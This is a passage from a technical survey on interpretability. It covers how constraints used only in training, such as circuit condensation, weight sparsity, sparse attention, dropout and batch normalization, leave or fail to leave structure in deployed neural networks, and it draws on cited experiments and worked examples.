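Some routes outside the circuit clearly affect the output. On the agreement task, the circuits had slightly higher median accuracy than the original models (0.777 against 0.764), and Senthil Kumar suggests that closing edges can remove distracting pathways. Reopening the edges brings those pathways back. On the indirect-object task, the condensed circuit in GPT-2 contains 17 of the 26 heads in the published mechanism. Three of the eight backup heads are missing from the circuit but still present in the open model.

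Checking that a circuit has no unnecessary edges doesn't rule out such routes. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each of the 19 smallest circuits and found that 11 could not lose any edges. Every edge in those 11 is therefore necessary when the rest of the network is closed, but a second route could make the whole circuit dispensable once the rest is open.

The circuits' performance also depends on which activations the closed edges carry. When Senthil Kumar replaced corrupted activations with average ones, documentation circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one in a third model scored 0.92. A circuit that performs well with one kind of replacement may therefore not perform well with another. The open model is a further case, because those edges then carry clean activations.

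Finally, the adapter has side effects that the acceptance rule did not detect. With every edge open, perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard text dataset, was a median 9% higher than in the original models and about 70% higher in the worst case. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

### Transformers that keep their zeros

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues avoid the problem of restoration because their cut connections stay cut after training. During training, gradients remain dense, so a zeroed weight can return if its update makes it large enough to displace another.

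Each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels. Gao and colleagues measured the sixteenfold reduction in circuit size by training masks to isolate the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple Python tasks.

These masks are used to analyze the model and play no part in training it. A circuit that works while the rest of the model is frozen may still be an inaccurate description of the whole model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, using short stories instead of code, and then found several mismatches between the circuits and the model.

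One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to produce "is" after a male name and an action, and "when" after a female name and an action, instead of "he" and "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find, but pruning still produced a compact circuit for a task the model had no reason to have learned.

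In another case, an attention head in the complete model focused on the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. This still produced the right answer because the remaining channels responded almost only to names. The complete model has many other active channels, so equal attention would not work there.

Drori also tested whether the pruned circuits generalize. A model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and Drori pruned it using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can also get these prompts right by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The complete model was right on 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost always wrong on those prompts.

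Normalization may be part of the problem. Removing components shrinks the final activations, so the last normalization step scales them up more, and a weak signal can then determine the output. When Drori fixed the scale to that of the complete model, the circuits became much larger, and generalization improved in one model but worsened in another.

Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Drori usually replaced removed activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori concedes that averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had also checked that freezing only the circuit, with the rest of the model intact, damages performance, which is evidence against their circuits being pure artefacts.

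A reply to Drori's post recommends closing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the other components, so that a circuit can't depend on one exact combination being closed. The same test would suit Circuit Condensation, because a circuit that worked with many different subsets closed would be more likely to also describe the fully open model, in which nothing is closed.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) ablates one weight at a time rather than removing many at once. A language model is shown the text where the ablation changes the predictions most and writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers then remove the weight's effect everywhere except where the rule applies. If the rule is good, this restores most of the lost performance, while keeping the effect only where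 the rule does not apply restores little.

Each rule was scored on ten new samples of text. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the nonzero weights tested had reliable rules, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, which is also dense. This is evidence for sparse training that doesn't depend on pruned circuits. But a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most of the nonzero weights tested in the sparse models had no reliable rule.

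### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

If a developer deploys the sparse model, the constraint is still in place and the analysis applies to the network that people use. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models of comparable capability. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train new models for interpretability is a downside, which the team accepts because it makes the circuits very clean.

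The alternative is to deploy an ordinary dense model and explain it through a sparse one. The constraint then shapes only the sparse model, so the structure it creates cannot survive in the deployed model in the usual sense. For the explanation to work, the dense model must have a corresponding structure of its own, and the sparse model must reveal it.

Gao and colleagues try to ensure this with bridges, which translate between the two models before each attention and MLP block. An encoder f_i converts the dense activations h_i^d into sparse ones, and a decoder g_i converts h_i^s back. Training uses the ordinary prediction loss and three others:

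- Translation: f_i(h_i^d) should be close to h_i^s, and g_i(h_i^s) close to h_i^d.
- Dense to sparse: the early layers of the dense model run first, f_i translates their result, and the sparse model finishes. The output should match that of the dense model.
- Sparse to dense: the sparse model starts, g_i translates, and the dense model finishes. The output should again match.

Without the last two terms, a sparse model could reproduce the dense model's final answers while computing them quite differently. These terms make that harder by requiring each model to continue from the other's intermediate results. Training covers only passes that switch between the models once, out of the 2^L possible mixtures for L layers.

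To test the result, Gao and colleagues changed a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in a four-layer dense model. Changing the channel's value from double to single sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark. Changing a second channel, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect in the expected direction.

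These interventions show that the dense model responds to the translated feature, but not that it normally computes the feature through the same circuit or that it has no other way to reach the answer. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They have some independent evidence of shared behaviour, since the long lists that cause errors in the sparse model's bracket counter also cause errors in dense models of similar ability.

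### Attention that stays sparse after training

Sparse attention post-training modifies an existing model instead of building a second one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate A_ij to each attention edge, which decides whether token i can receive information from token j through a given head:

A_ij ~ Bernoulli(σ(q_i · k_j))

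output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)] V

The vectors q and k are the queries and keys that attention already uses, and σ turns their match into a probability that the gate is open. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at or below a target τ. It puts more weight on closing gates when the loss is below τ and less when the loss is above it.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges active, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. Their losses stayed within 0.01 of targets set slightly above the original losses. Circuits for several tasks had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than in the original models. For example, the circuit for copying a letter from earlier in the text had 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original.

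The penalty on open gates is a training-only constraint, but the gates are part of the deployed model, and removing them would change the computation considerably. In the sparse GPT-2, each head has on average far less than one active edge per token. When a token has no open gate in a head, that head adds nothing for that token. Ordinary softmax weights always add up to 1, so without gates the same head would add a weighted average of the earlier tokens. Draye and colleagues do not report what happens when the gates are removed.

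The sparse model does not reliably show how the original works either. On two tasks, the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 shared about 40–50% of their most important heads. Individual attention edges overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues regard this as an expected result of reorganizing the computation, since they want to deploy the sparse model rather than explain the original.

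Such percentages depend on how researchers compare circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. Groups of connections overlapped little between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero, sometimes barely more than by chance. The lists of selected heads looked much more alike, but only when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads. Breaking the ties at random sharply reduced the overlap, so some of the apparent agreement between the models came from the tie-breaking rule.

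## Dropout, the random removal of units during training

Like circuit condensation, dropout removes parts of a network during training and restores them afterwards, but it chooses those parts at random for each training example. Developers use it to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training data that don't hold for new data. Although dropout wasn't intended to make networks easier to analyse, it changes how a network divides work among its units, and the weights keep that division after the random removal stops.

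Liu, Bauer and Manning write in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) that early networks dropped half of their units, while the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 dropped 10%. No dropout is reported for more recent models such as LLaMA. The effects below therefore matter most for older language models and for image networks, although interpretability researchers still often study GPT-2.

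### Rescaling and the average over training

For each training example, dropout multiplies every activation hᵢ by a random number mᵢ, which is 1 with probability q (the keep rate) and 0 otherwise. The deployed network keeps every unit, so without a correction its later layers would receive larger sums than they did in training. The original correction multiplies the weights by q at deployment. The version in common use today divides by q during training instead and leaves the deployed network alone:

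training: (mᵢ/q) · hᵢ

deployment: hᵢ

The factor mᵢ/q is 1 on average, so if the next layer only computes a weighted sum, its average output over all masks is exactly the sum that the deployed network computes. The same holds for a whole network of such layers.

This equality can fail even for a single nonlinear unit. A ReLU outputs zero whenever its input is negative. With one input of 1, a weight of 1, a threshold of 1 and a keep rate of 0.5, it computes ReLU(2m − 1) in training, where m is 1 when the input is kept and 0 when it is dropped. The output equals m in both cases, so it averages 0.5. In use, the unit computes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so it does not respond to an input that activated it half of the time in training.

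The gap between a unit's average output in training and its output when deployed is usually smaller for units with many inputs, because the effects of randomly dropping inputs partly cancel. If a hundred inputs with weights of 0.01 replace the single input, the average output in training is only about 0.04, while the deployed unit still outputs 0.

### Measuring and shrinking the gap

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Dropout with Expectation-Linear Regularization*, define the gap for a whole network as

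gap = E_x ‖ E_m[f(x, m)] − f(x, E[m]) ‖

The first term inside the bars is the network's output on x averaged over all masks, and the second is the output of the single network deployed after training. Ma and colleagues call a layer expectation-linear if the two are equal. Layers that only compute weighted sums are always expectation-linear. For deep networks, they prove an upper limit on the difference between the two outputs. The limit levels off with depth if each layer, after allowing for the keep rate, shrinks changes in its input, and grows exponentially if each layer amplifies them.

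Nobody can compute the exact average for a large network, because a layer of 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks. Ma and colleagues estimated it from 100 random masks. The table gives their percentage error rates on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR). The MNIST network has three layers of 1,024 ReLU units.

| Test set | Deployed network | Average of 100 dropout passes | Deployed network, trained with penalty |
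|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.82 | 12.16 | 12.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.22 | 36.01 | 36.25 |

The first two columns use the same weights, so the difference between them is the effect of replacing the average with a single network. Performance drops by 0.66 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on CIFAR-100, which is small but consistent.

The last column shows what happens when the loss includes a penalty on the gap. During training, the computer runs each example once with a random mask and once with the full network, and adds

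λ ‖ f(x, m) − f(x, E[m]) ‖²

This recovers most of the lost accuracy without running 100 passes. Raising λ further kept shrinking the gap but did not keep improving accuracy.

Training with this penalty reduces the gap, as intended, but also pushes the network towards outputs that don't depend on which units are present. This is because the squared difference, averaged over masks, equals the squared gap plus the variance of the output across masks. In the ReLU example, the average is 0.5, with 0.25 from the squared gap and 0.25 from the variance.

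R-Drop, a later method, works only on this dependence. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, run each example twice with different random masks, which gives two sets of output probabilities, P₁ and P₂. The loss is

L = −log P₁(y|x) − log P₂(y|x) + (α/2) [ KL(P₁‖P₂) + KL(P₂‖P₁) ]

Here y is the correct answer and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The full network never appears in this loss. For a model with a single linear layer, normalization and a softmax, Liang and colleagues prove that if the average divergence between random sub-networks is at most ε, the difference between their average loss and the full network's loss is below c√ε, where c is a constant.

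R-Drop raised the average score on eight translation tasks from 32.44 to 34.68 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it raised BERT's average from 82.85 to 84.06. These gains don't show how much the mismatch had lowered scores, because forcing two random sub-networks to agree also regularizes the model more strongly. The experiments by Ma and colleagues are better evidence of the mismatch's effect because they compare two ways of running the same weights.

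### Where dropout sits in a transformer

*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) identifies the order of two operations as another source of mismatch in transformers. The usual design applies dropout to the output u of an attention or MLP block, then adds the result to the residual stream. The next block first normalizes the stream, dividing it by the root mean square of its entries.

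Dropout leaves the average of u unchanged but makes its values more extreme, since some become zero and the rest grow. The average square of the stream therefore rises, and the normalization step divides by a larger number in training than in use. If p is the share of units dropped and the layer is very wide, with independent entries, the average input to a unit in the next layer during training is c times its value in use, where

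c = (1 + κp/(1 − p))^(−1/2)

and κ is the mean square of u divided by the mean square of the whole stream. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, c is about 0.91. The deployed units then receive average inputs about 10% larger than those they were trained on. (A similar shift occurs when dropout comes before batch normalization.)

Vasylenko and colleagues moved dropout to after the normalization step, just before the weights that read from the stream. This makes the averages equal in training and use, but the units' inputs still vary more in training. A further version, variance-preserving affine dropout (VPAD), also corrects most of the difference in variance by rescaling and shifting the masked values.

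They tested the three placements on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens (4K). They modified its attention, trained it on another billion tokens at the same length with p = 0.3, and then tested it on longer texts. The table gives scores out of 100 on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, and on its simplest task, finding one planted fact.

| Continued training | RULER, 4K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 16K | Planted fact, 16K | Planted fact, 256K |
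|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Before normalization | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| After normalization | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VPAD | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 100.0 | 99.2 |

The two ordinary placements score about the same at the training length, so a test at that length would not reveal the mismatch. At four times that length, one model still works but the other fails. The difference between training and use matters here only on inputs unlike those seen in training.

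However, this comparison doesn't isolate the shift in averages, because the two placements also regularize the model differently. Dropout after normalization masks the entire stream, while the usual placement masks only the latest block's output. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because both methods mask the same values. Correcting the variance helped there too, but by only about four points at 8K and 16K. All three kinds of dropout lowered RULER scores at 4K.

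### What dropout leaves in the weights

The mismatch described so far is in the activations, which return to their undropped form as soon as dropout is turned off. Turning it off doesn't change the weights, so dropout's effects on them remain.

The toy network from earlier, y = (w₁ + w₂)x with target x, shows the basic effect. Suppose x = 1 and dropout removes each connection independently with a keep rate of 0.5. Four masks are equally likely:

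- Neither connection is present: the output is 0 and the squared error is 1.
- Only the first is present: the error is (2w₁ − 1)².
- Only the second is present: the error is (2w₂ − 1)².
- Both are present: the error is (2w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)².

Their average simplifies to

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₁² + w₂²

The first term is the ordinary error of the full network, and the other two are the variance that dropout adds. The total is smallest at w₁ = w₂ = 1/3, where it equals 1/3. If the network used only one connection, the best weight would be 1/2 and the expected loss would also be 1/2. Dropout therefore favours splitting the weight equally between the two connections, whatever the starting weights. Without dropout, the split depended on the starting weights, and training ended at 0.4 and 0.6.

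The deployed network gives 2x/3, which falls short of the target. The shortfall comes from the trained weights, since the rescaling is exact in a linear network and the average output in training is also 2x/3. Training favors smaller weights because they reduce the error caused by random removal. The shortfall shrinks at higher keep rates and with more connections. At a keep rate of 0.9, each of the two weights is about 0.47 and their sum is about 0.95. With n parallel connections and a keep rate of 0.5, each weight is 1/(n + 1), so ten connections produce 10/11 of the target.

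In this network, dropout acts exactly like a penalty on the squared weights. The equal division is a property of the final parameters, so it remains in the deployed network, as it would after training with an ordinary penalty. Ablating one of the ten connections reduces the output by only a tenth.

### Clusters of neurons

Real networks have far more ways to respond to dropout. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for one kind of structure using only the weights. They treated each neuron as a point and each weight's absolute value as the strength of a link, then used an algorithm to divide the network into 12 groups. To compute their score, the normalized cut, they found the share of each group's link strength that leads outside the group and added up the 12 shares. A lower score means the groups are more separate.

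They trained five networks for every setting and then pruned them, gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero. Because the spread of weight sizes alone can affect the score, they also compared each network with 50 copies of it with the weights shuffled within each layer. The last column shows how many networks scored lower than all of their shuffled copies, first without dropout and then with it. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and VGG is a larger image network.

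| Pruned network | Cut without dropout | Cut with dropout | Lower than all shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 8.88 | 8.35 | 5 of 5, 5 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 8.69 | 8.11 | 5 of 5, 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.46 | 10.27 | 0 of 5, 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 10.38 | 9.97 | 0 of 5, 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.13 | 6.34 | 0 of 5, 5 of 5 |

In the MNIST MLPs, dropout lowers the average share of a group's link strength that leaves the group from 74% to 70%. The change is reliable, but the groups are still far from being separate modules. The VGG networks changed much more. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), remarks that dropout might have been expected to make networks less modular, since it encourages a neuron to draw on many others in case some are missing.

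Much of the effect depends on pruning, which is not standard practice. Before pruning, dropout lowered the MLPs' scores only slightly, from 10.02 to 9.97 on MNIST and from 9.88 to 9.70 on Fashion-MNIST. In the VGG networks it raised the score from 8.19 to 8.84. The networks that most developers deploy may therefore show little or none of this structure.

Dropout doesn't create clusters by itself either. When Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on random images with random labels, the networks without dropout memorized them, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With dropout, average accuracy was only 21%, and six of the ten networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Clusters seem to form as the network learns, so dropout can prevent them by preventing learning.

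### More copies of fewer features

Clusters describe how neurons are connected but not what they represent. Features are directly visible in the small model that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves this model's outputs unchanged, so its hidden layer has no preferred neurons. Dropout changes this because it removes individual neurons, so it matters which directions line up with them.

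Suppose two neurons store two features, a and b. If each feature has its own neuron, losing the second neuron destroys b and leaves a intact. Now suppose the first neuron stores a + b and the second stores a − b, up to a constant. With both neurons present, later layers can separate the two features perfectly. Without the second, they receive only a + b and can't separate them. Spreading the features across both neurons therefore keeps some information about each when one neuron is lost, but the features interfere with each other.

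Dropout's effect on how features align with neurons seems to depend on the dropout rate. In small experiments with sparse features and two neurons, low rates pushed the features away from the directions of single neurons, while rates above about 50% aligned them with single neurons. Dropout also tended to reduce superposition. With five features and two neurons, a model with 40% dropout never formed the original model's pentagon, and instead placed features in opposite pairs along the neurons' directions. However, when features were common and differed in importance, dropout made superposition slightly more likely. The models with heavy dropout also reconstructed their inputs less well, so lost capacity may explain part of the change.

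Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, explain why a deep network under dropout should favour redundancy. If a layer stores information without repetition, dropout erases a share D of it, and the next dropout layer erases the same share of what remains. After N layers, a fraction (1 − D)ᴺ is left. A redundant code stores less to begin with, but it can use its repetition to repair the damage at every layer, so a fraction 1 − D of the original capacity gets through all N layers. With 20% dropout and ten layers, 11% of the original capacity gets through without redundancy and 80% with it.

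Their measurements fit this account. They trained image networks with different dropout rates and examined how the activations varied together. With more dropout, a few shared patterns accounted for more of the variation, as we would expect if many neurons carried the same information. Random combinations of neurons also predicted more of the input.

One might conclude that dropout makes neurons represent more features each, and therefore increases superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found the reverse. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a layer's activations and computed pᵢ, the share of the total activation that belongs to feature i. Their count of effective features is

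F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2.

Bereska and colleagues trained small MLPs with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three tasks at once. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 90%, F fell steadily, by up to 50%. Narrow networks lost features most sharply.

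The two findings are compatible because redundancy concerns how many neurons carry the same feature, while superposition concerns how many different features the layer holds. For example, twelve neurons can carry twelve features once each or four features three times each, and the second arrangement has more redundancy but fewer features. A single neuron may respond to several features in either case, so an increase in such mixed neurons doesn't imply that the layer represents more features.

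This explanation also accounts for the difference between narrow and wide networks, since a wide network has room for copies without losing features. But accuracy fell along with the feature count, so the network may have failed to learn some of the missing features. Bereska and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and exploratory, and they did not directly check whether the remaining features had more copies.

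If dropout makes a language model store facts in several places, changing a fact should be harder. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT models they had trained from scratch with different dropout rates. They swapped the objects of known facts, as if teaching the model that the capital of France is Rome, then checked whether it gave the new answer across several phrasings and kept its answers about unrelated facts.

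One editing method, MEND, uses an auxiliary network to turn a gradient into a weight change. It succeeded significantly more often on models trained without dropout, given enough training, although Liu and colleagues describe these models as only slightly more editable. The other method, ReFT, intervenes on activations instead, and its success rate did not differ significantly with or without dropout. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leaves multiple independent copies of a fact, so MEND has more to change.

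The result is indirect evidence, because Liu and colleagues didn't locate the copies. The models without dropout also had a lower loss and, after fine-tuning, answered questions more accurately. A generally better model might be easier to edit for reasons unrelated to how many copies it has. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, dropout also raised the loss and made the models worse at grammar, even when Liu and colleagues used it only in the first 35% of training.

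### Self-repair without dropout

Dropout might also explain self-repair, whose best-known example is the backup heads in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers who described these heads suspected dropout as the cause.

The suspicion was reasonable because a network trained with dropout is trained to work with units missing, and it could learn to compensate for them. Suppose a later unit passes on the larger of two identical signals. Losing either signal doesn't change its output, so dropout would favor this arrangement.

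McGrath and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. Its developers had trained it without dropout or stochastic depth, a similar method that skips whole layers. The prompts were 1,209 factual statements to complete, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score (logit) of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and remeasured the direct effects of all the later layers.

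Later layers compensated for the missing layer by changing what they contributed. Without this compensation, the answer's score would have fallen by at least that layer's direct effect. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also compensated by lowering it less after an ablation.

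The two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers, where the effects were strongest. For example, if a layer contributed 2 points, removing it might lower the final score by only 0.6 points. The balance between the two changes shifted with depth. At layer 23 of 32, almost the entire response came from MLPs that had stopped lowering the answer's score, so the image of new heads growing is a little misleading there.

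This shows that self-repair can arise without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say that it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2, since the same behaviour could have more than one cause. They also studied only one model, ablated whole layers and used only factual prompts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed most of these restrictions. They ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, on general text instead of a single task. Their measure is

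self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

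Part of the effect requires no backup component at all. As in Drori's pruned circuits, removing a useful head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalization step scales up whatever remains. If that step divides the stream by S before the ablation and by S′ after it, and no other component changes,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the correct token has a score of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda confirmed the effect with heads in the last layer of a small Pythia model, where no later head or MLP could have responded. They estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair overall. Some of the rest comes from a few MLP neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt.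 These neurons normally cancel the head's output, and they cancel less of it once the head is ablated.

Normalization is part of the architecture, so this share of self-repair should occur whether or not a model was trained with dropout. The cause of the rest is unsettled. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would encourage robustness much as dropout does. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer refines the current prediction, so later layers would correct an error caused by an ablation like any other error.

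In the two-weight network, ablating w₁ halves the deployed output, from 2x/3 to x/3. The contribution of w₂ is x/3 both before and after, so self-repair is zero by Rushing and Nanda's measure. Dropout has made the network less dependent on either connection, but neither compensates for the loss of the other. In larger networks, dropout can similarly explain why an ablation does little damage when the computation is spread across many units. If later components change their contributions after an ablation, dropout is at most one possible cause.

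Even in a network trained without dropout, a weak ablation effect therefore doesn't establish that a structure is absent. Measuring direct effects before and after the ablation helps distinguish shared work from self-repair. How much dropout adds to self-repair is still unknown, and finding out requires models that differ only in their dropout rate. Liu and colleagues have trained and released such models, including Pythia models with and without dropout, so the comparison would not require a new training run.

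## Batch normalization, whose statistics change between training and use

During training, batch normalization makes a network's output for one example depend on the other examples in the batch, much as dropout makes it depend on a random mask. Developers of image networks use batch normalization because it speeds up training and makes the result less sensitive to the step size and the starting weights. At deployment, the network uses stored averages instead of the batch's statistics, so the same weights compute a different function.

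### One value, three outputs

Suppose a unit has the value x on one example in a batch B. The layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation, but where these come from depends on the mode:

training: (x − μ_B) / √(σ²_B + ε)

deployment: (x − μ_stored) / √(σ²_stored + ε)

Here σ² is the variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A learned scale and shift follow in both modes. The stored values are moving averages, which the software updates after every training batch:

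μ_stored ← λ · μ_stored + (1 − λ) · μ_B

The variance has the same kind of update, and λ is typically about 0.9.

During training, the layer's output for the value 4 depends on the rest of the batch. In the batch {2, 4}, the mean is 3 and the variance is 1, so 4 becomes 1. In the batch {4, 6}, the mean is 5 and the variance is still 1, so 4 becomes −1. With a stored mean of 4 and a stored variance of 1, the deployed layer always turns 4 into 0. As in the dropout example, a ReLU after this layer outputs 0.5 on average in training but 0 in use.

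In the notation f(x; θ, c), c is the rest of the batch. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) points out that changing one example in a batch changes the representation of every other example, and that stacking several batch normalization layers amplifies the difference.

Developers can't avoid the mismatch by using the moving averages during training. The batch mean and variance depend on the weights, and gradient descent takes this into account. According to *Batch Renormalization* (2017), if moving averages replace these batch statistics, gradient descent and the normalization counteract each other, and the parameters grow without limit while the loss doesn't improve.

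### Variance shift after dropout

Stored averages can describe training accurately and still be wrong for the deployed network. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, show that this happens when dropout comes before batch normalization. Dropout's rescaling preserves the mean of the activations but not their variance. If the input has mean c and variance v, and the keep rate is q, then

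variance in training = (c² + v)/q − c²

variance in use = v

If activations have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, dropout with a keep rate of 0.5 raises their variance to 2 in training, because half become zero and the others double. The batch normalization layer stores this variance of 2, but its deployed input has a variance of 1. Its normalized output therefore has a variance of 0.5, while the later layers learned from inputs with a variance of 1.

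Li and colleagues ran two image networks, DenseNet and PreResNet, on their own training images in both training and evaluation mode. Accuracy was significantly lower in evaluation mode, even though the weights and images were the same. To test whether the stored averages were responsible, they recomputed them with dropout turned off, without changing the weights. The table gives the error rates on the CIFAR-100 test set, in percent, averaged over five runs. Dropout removed half of the activations just before the last batch normalization layer in each block.

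| Network | No dropout | Dropout | Dropout, averages recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet | 23.73 | 32.45 | 26.57 |
| ResNeXt | 17.78 | 19.04 | 18.24 |
| Wide ResNet | 19.17 | 21.08 | 20.70 |
| DenseNet | 22.58 | 31.45 | 26.98 |

The new averages recover about two thirds of the lost accuracy in PreResNet and half in DenseNet, so a large part of what these networks had learned was intact, but the deployed network was scaling it wrongly. The remaining loss has no clear explanation. Dropout may have led to worse weights, or the distributions may still differ in ways that correcting the mean and variance doesn't fix.

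The simplest remedy is to apply dropout only after the last batch normalization layer. With 10% dropout there, DenseNet's error was 21.86%, slightly lower than without dropout. Li and colleagues also tried multiplying each activation by 1 + r, where r is a random number between −β and β. For inputs with a mean of zero, the variance in use is then 3/(3 + β²) of the variance in training. This is 99.7% when β is 0.1, compared with 90% for ordinary 10% dropout.

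In *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) instead recommend placing dropout after the last batch normalization layer of a residual block but before the block's last weights. A residual block adds its output to its input, which can reduce the relative mismatch in variance. Suppose the output has a variance of 2 in training and 1 in use, while the input has a variance of 3 in both. The next normalization layer then receives a variance of 5 in training and 4 in use, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.25. The paper also qualifies a claim by Li and colleagues that wide layers reduce the shift, since width has little effect when the weights average zero.

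### Recomputing the averages before deployment

Even without dropout, the moving averages lag behind the weights, because they include batches that an earlier version of the network processed. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, recompute the averages by freezing the weights and running the network on 1,000 to 10,000 training images, all weighted equally. They tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained in very large batches. After 30 of 100 passes through the data, recomputing cut the error from 52.8% to 39.4%. At the end of training, it cut the error only from 24.0% to 23.7%, so the moving averages are usually good enough for a finished network.

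Very small groups are an exception. When the network normalized over two images at a time, recomputing the statistics reduced the final error from 35.5% to 32.0%, but a network that normalized over 32 images reached 23.5%. Using each test batch's own statistics reduced the error by roughly another 6.5 points. The weights therefore allowed much higher accuracy than the deployed network achieved. But using test-batch statistics is rarely acceptable in deployment, since one user's answer would depend on other users' inputs.

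Wu and Johnson also tried fixing the averages for the last 20 of the 100 passes, so that the weights could adapt to the deployed form. This gave an error of 25.2%, even though the network had normalized over pairs of images until then. As with gradient routing, some training in the deployed form removed most of the mismatch. But the mismatch isn't always harmful. With larger groups, the stored averages gave a lower validation error than batch statistics did, probably because a little noise in training discourages overfitting.

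The stored averages are as much a part of the deployed computation as the weights. When Wu and Johnson recomputed them on low-contrast images, the error on such images fell from 40.8% to 33.1%, but the error on normal images rose from 23.4% to 39.7%. Two deployed copies with identical weights can therefore behave very differently, and an analysis of one may not hold for the other. (Weights that oscillate during training for quantization can also corrupt the averages.)

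### Networks that read the rest of the batch

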